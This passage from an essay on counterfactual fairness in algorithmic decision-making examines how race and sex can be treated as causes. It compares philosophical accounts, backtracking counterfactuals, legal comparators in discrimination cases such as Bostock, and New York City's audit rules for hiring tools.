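Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but reject the conclusion. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red, and both explanations are true at different levels of detail. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, yet colour still explains the pecking. They likewise treat race as a high-level summary of facts about appearance, ancestry and social position. Changing race means changing enough of those facts, and race and its constituents never have to appear as separate variables in one model.

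Changing a person's race in a causal model requires a rule, called an alignment, for which combinations of detailed facts count as which race. It also requires causal consistency, which means that different ways of making the same high-level change lead to the same outcome. For example, if a bird pecks at red objects but not blue ones, changing an object from crimson to cyan should stop the pecking, and so should changing it from scarlet to turquoise.

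An auditor could test causal consistency directly. Suppose that belonging to group A = 1 consists of having a certain ancestry and living in one of five districts. The auditor builds five counterparts of an applicant, one for each district, and submits them to the classifier. If it accepts three and rejects two, "the effect of group membership" on this applicant isn't a single quantity, and the auditor should report the range. The alignment remains open to dispute, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge, because people disagree about which facts make up a race.

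### Choices hidden in the comparison world

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that a counterfactual has no truth value until someone decides which imaginary worlds to compare with ours. The philosopher David Lewis proposed using the worlds most similar to ours, but similarity is vague. For example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true. But a world with a nuclear holocaust is very different from ours, so a world in which the button failed might count as more similar, which would make the sentence false.

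A structural causal model replaces this vague notion with a rule that changes the equation for A and keeps the noise and every other equation. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this only moves the choice into the model, because someone with a particular view of society decided what its variables and arrows represent. Flow audits support their argument, since the counterpart depends partly on the arrows, the order of the features and the same-rank assumption, few of which can be settled with data.

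They overstate their case in saying that counterfactual fairness assumes everything else about a person stays the same. The definition fixes the background factors and lets grades, income or neighbourhood change. Their claim that the criterion probably commits its users to a biological view of race is also too strong, since an auditor can define the race variable as a social position. But they give sound practical advice, listing questions to answer before using a counterfactual, including what race is taken to be, whom the designers consulted, why certain facts stay fixed, and what is lost by coding race as a variable.

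An auditor who answers these questions in writing is treating the model as a stated convention, and none of the objections apply to that use. But as with the same-rank assumption, a convention can't show that this person would have got the loan if they had been white.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In the most popular reply to Holland, James Greiner and Donald Rubin treat the decision-maker's perception of a person's race as the cause. A perception happens at a particular moment, and an experimenter can change it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research, where writers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the American legal term for direct discrimination.

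Kusner and colleagues also appealed to race perception to defend treating race as a cause. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed account of what people perceive when they perceive race, so appealing to perception postpones the question of what race is.

This reply makes the flow unnecessary. Everything that happened before the moment of perception stays the same, including the applicant's schooling and test score, so the counterpart is the same record with a different name or a different entry for race, as in column-flipping tests. Under this definition, the college's flip rate is zero. An auditor who wants scores to change as well has to mean something longer, such as being perceived as a member of the other group by parents, teachers and neighbours since birth, and no experimenter can assign a whole upbringing.

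In a brief defence, Silva gives the name "zombie" argument to the inference that no aspect of race can be a cause because race is complex and there is no obvious way to intervene on all of it. The inference is invalid, since a name on an application is one aspect of race and can clearly affect an employer. Silva also repeats another statistician's jibe that many who deny race can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in saying that race doesn't cause anyone's SAT score. The service did publish Holland's 2003 report, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is right. Even if some aspects of race can be causes, the auditor still has to say which aspect the flow has changed.

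### A name on a CV and a life from birth

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. The perception account fits this case well. The experimenters changed the name, left the qualifications alone and observed the response, so they didn't need to model how anyone's life would have gone if their race had been different.

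Critics of the causal approach don't dispute that the experiment found discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann says it is convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. She objects to the claim that it isolated race. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, may suggest something different to an employer under the name Jamal than under the name Greg. The name changed the meaning of the other lines even though their wording stayed the same. Both sides would still reach the same verdict on an employer or a classifier that reads CVs. An auditor can swap the names and count the changed decisions without settling what race is.

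It is much harder to interpret a counterfactual in which someone has lived from birth as another sex. Chance decides sex at conception, so the average difference between people born male and female has a fairly clear causal meaning, provided nobody is missing from the data. The counterfactual for a single person is unclear, because a different sperm cell would also have carried different versions of many other genes, and decades of different treatment would have followed. Holland's worry that this is no longer the same unit is therefore serious here. The constructivist objection is weaker, because one more girl born in a given year would not change the social meaning of sex.

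A change of race is harder to define than a change of sex because no comparable lottery assigns race. Mossé and colleagues mention the suggestion of altering a foetus's genes and giving it to a mother of the matching race, but courts and social scientists clearly don't mean anything like that. An auditor who changes sex from birth can at least name the event that differs. Changing race from birth also requires deciding whether the parents, the home and the inheritance change with it.

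### Backtracking counterfactuals

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid having to define a change of race or sex by leaving both as they are. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation in the causal model and let the background factors differ. They ask what would explain a rejected applicant being accepted, rather than what would have happened if the applicant were of another race.

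The calculation needs a distribution P(U* | U), which says what background factors U* we are willing to imagine for someone whose actual ones are U. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Use the person's record and the imagined outcome together to infer U and U*.
2. Discard U by averaging over it.
3. Run the unchanged equations on U* to obtain the imagined features.

Bynum and colleagues divide the background factors into those a person could change and those they could not. In their simplest version, the changeable factors are drawn afresh from their distribution in the whole population, and the others stay fixed. They then choose an "opportunity set" S, the changeable factors and features that they think represent someone's opportunity. A predictor gives a person equal opportunity if

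$$P(S^* \mid E,\; \hat{Y}^* = y^*) = P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = y^*)$$

for every outcome y\*. The asterisks mark imagined values, and E is the person's record, here including the decision they actually got. In words, the ways in which this person could have got the outcome should be the same as for the population at large.

The college accepts applicants in group A = 0 only if U exceeds 1, and applicants in group A = 1 only if U exceeds 0. If S contains only U, the average U among the imagined acceptances is 1.53 for group A = 0 and 0.80 for group A = 1, so the classifier fails the test. It would pass if it used the same cut-off for U in both groups. The test doesn't require each applicant to have a counterpart in the other group, but comparing U between groups still assumes that the same value means the same thing in both.

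If the score X is added to the opportunity set, even the rule based on U fails, and so does a coin toss, because scores are a point higher on average in group A = 1. The coin gives everyone the same chance, but the average scores of the people it accepts still differ between the groups.

Bynum and colleagues found this pattern in a random sample of 5,000 students from the law-school data. They compared a random predictor, one that used every variable, one that left out race and sex, and a counterfactually fair one built from the residuals of grades and LSAT scores. When S contained only the two residuals, the random and counterfactually fair predictors had to pass, because neither depends on race once the residuals are given. When S also contained the LSAT score, all four failed. They conclude that if the gap in LSAT scores is unjust, no predictor can achieve fairness without a change to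 whatever produced the gap.

A related measure, effort, is how far a person is from the positions that would have given them the other outcome. In synthetic hiring data, changing an outcome usually took more effort for individuals when qualifications were unequal between age groups, but comparing whole groups often gave the opposite result.

The method avoids the objections about manipulating race, but someone still has to decide what a person could have changed and what counts as opportunity. Even a classifier that decides by coin toss can fail its criterion, so the criterion assesses the society around the classifier as well as the classifier itself. It also can't support the complaint most people want to make, that they would have been accepted if they had been of another race.

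### Two legal comparators

Courts face a version of this problem when they choose a comparator, the real or imaginary person whose treatment they compare with the complainant's. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) distinguish two kinds in *Mutatis Mutandis*. An all-else-equal comparator (*ceteris paribus*) differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. An adjusted comparator (*mutatis mutandis*) also differs in whatever the attribute has affected.

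In one example, a university refuses tenure to Clara, a researcher and mother, because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also published 12 and was also refused, so the all-else-equal comparison shows no discrimination. Vincent published 18 and got tenure. If Clara would have published about six more papers had she not been a mother, the adjusted comparison is with Vincent, and her discrimination claim succeeds. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) classes CV experiments as all-else-equal comparisons and counterfactual fairness as an adjusted comparison.

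Situation testing checks past decisions for discrimination. For each complainant, it compares the rejection rate among the k most similar people in their own group with the rate among the k most similar people in the other group. Counterfactual situation testing first generates the complainant's counterpart with a causal model, which could be a flow, and then searches the other group for people who resemble the counterpart.

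Álvarez and Ruggieri applied both methods to the law-school data, using an invented admissions rule that weights undergraduate grades at 60% and LSAT scores at 40%. The table shows how many non-white applicants and how many women each method flagged as possible victims of discrimination.

| Attribute and k | All else equal | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Race, k = 25 | 40 | 296 |
| Race, k = 50 | 61 | 337 |
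| Race, k = 500 | 108 | 605 |
| Sex, k = 25 | 117 | 106 |
| Sex, k = 50 | 229 | 253 |
| Sex, k = 500 | 492 | 605 |

The contrast comes from the fitted equations, which give a non-white applicant's white counterpart about 2.0 more points on the admissions score (maximum 22), but give a woman's male counterpart only 0.17 more. The all-else-equal figures need careful interpretation. The rule uses only grades and LSAT scores, so a white applicant with an identical record would always get the same decision, and those cases must come from neighbours who were not exact matches. Inexact matches probably also produced some of the adjusted cases, especially for sex.

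The choice of comparator also affects whether an audit finds favourable treatment. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) looked for women who had benefited from their sex, in data where each woman's generated male counterpart was at least as well placed as she was. The adjusted methods found none, but ordinary situation testing found some.

European law does not clearly favour either comparison. The all-else-equal comparison suits direct discrimination, where the decision rests on the protected attribute and in principle cannot be justified. Indirect discrimination works through an apparently neutral criterion, which the decision-maker can justify as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The adjusted comparison finds more of these cases, but a court would still have to hear the justification. Either comparison provides only *prima facie* evidence, enough to shift the burden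 of proof to the defendant.

### But-for causation in *Bostock*

American courts often describe the all-else-equal test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the question is what the employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. It relied on but-for causation, under which a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted by Mossé and colleagues).

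The Court imagined two employees who are both attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two also differ in sexual orientation. He argued that a gay man should instead be compared with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired.

A flow audit of the same people and decisions could support either side, depending on how someone coded the column for attraction. Suppose 5% of each sex are attracted only to their own sex and everyone else only to the other. If the column records "attracted to men", the value is 1 for 5% of men and 95% of women. A gay man is in the top 5% of men, so the audit compares him with a woman at the same rank. She is attracted to men, so the employer keeps her and the decision flips. If the column records "attracted to own sex", the value is 1 for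 5% of both sexes. The gay man's counterpart is now a lesbian, the employer fires her too, and the flip rate is zero.

So the adjusted comparison is not always more favourable to the complainant. In the second coding, it treats sexual orientation as a background factor, and any rule based only on background factors is counterfactually fair. An auditor who wants to follow *Bostock* has to hold attraction to men fixed and change only sex.

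The but-for test also misses decisions with two sufficient reasons. If an employer rejects all women and everyone with a low score, a woman whose male counterpart would also score low is rejected either way, so a flip rate would not count her. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the federal employment statute, Title VII, also covers practices in which sex was "a motivating factor" alongside others.

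### What New York City asks auditors to compute

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules, which it began to enforce in July 2023, require much simpler figures than a flow audit produces. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. For a tool that outputs scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of people scoring above the median. The rules set no pass mark and require no causal graph, counterparts or adjustment for qualifications.

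The college accepts 16% of one group and 50% of the other, so its impact ratio is 0.32. Neither this ratio nor the flow's flip rate can show whether group membership or the quality of regional schools caused the gap. The interviewers who rewarded assertiveness only in men would get a perfect impact ratio of 1, although 32% of their decisions would have changed with the applicant's sex.
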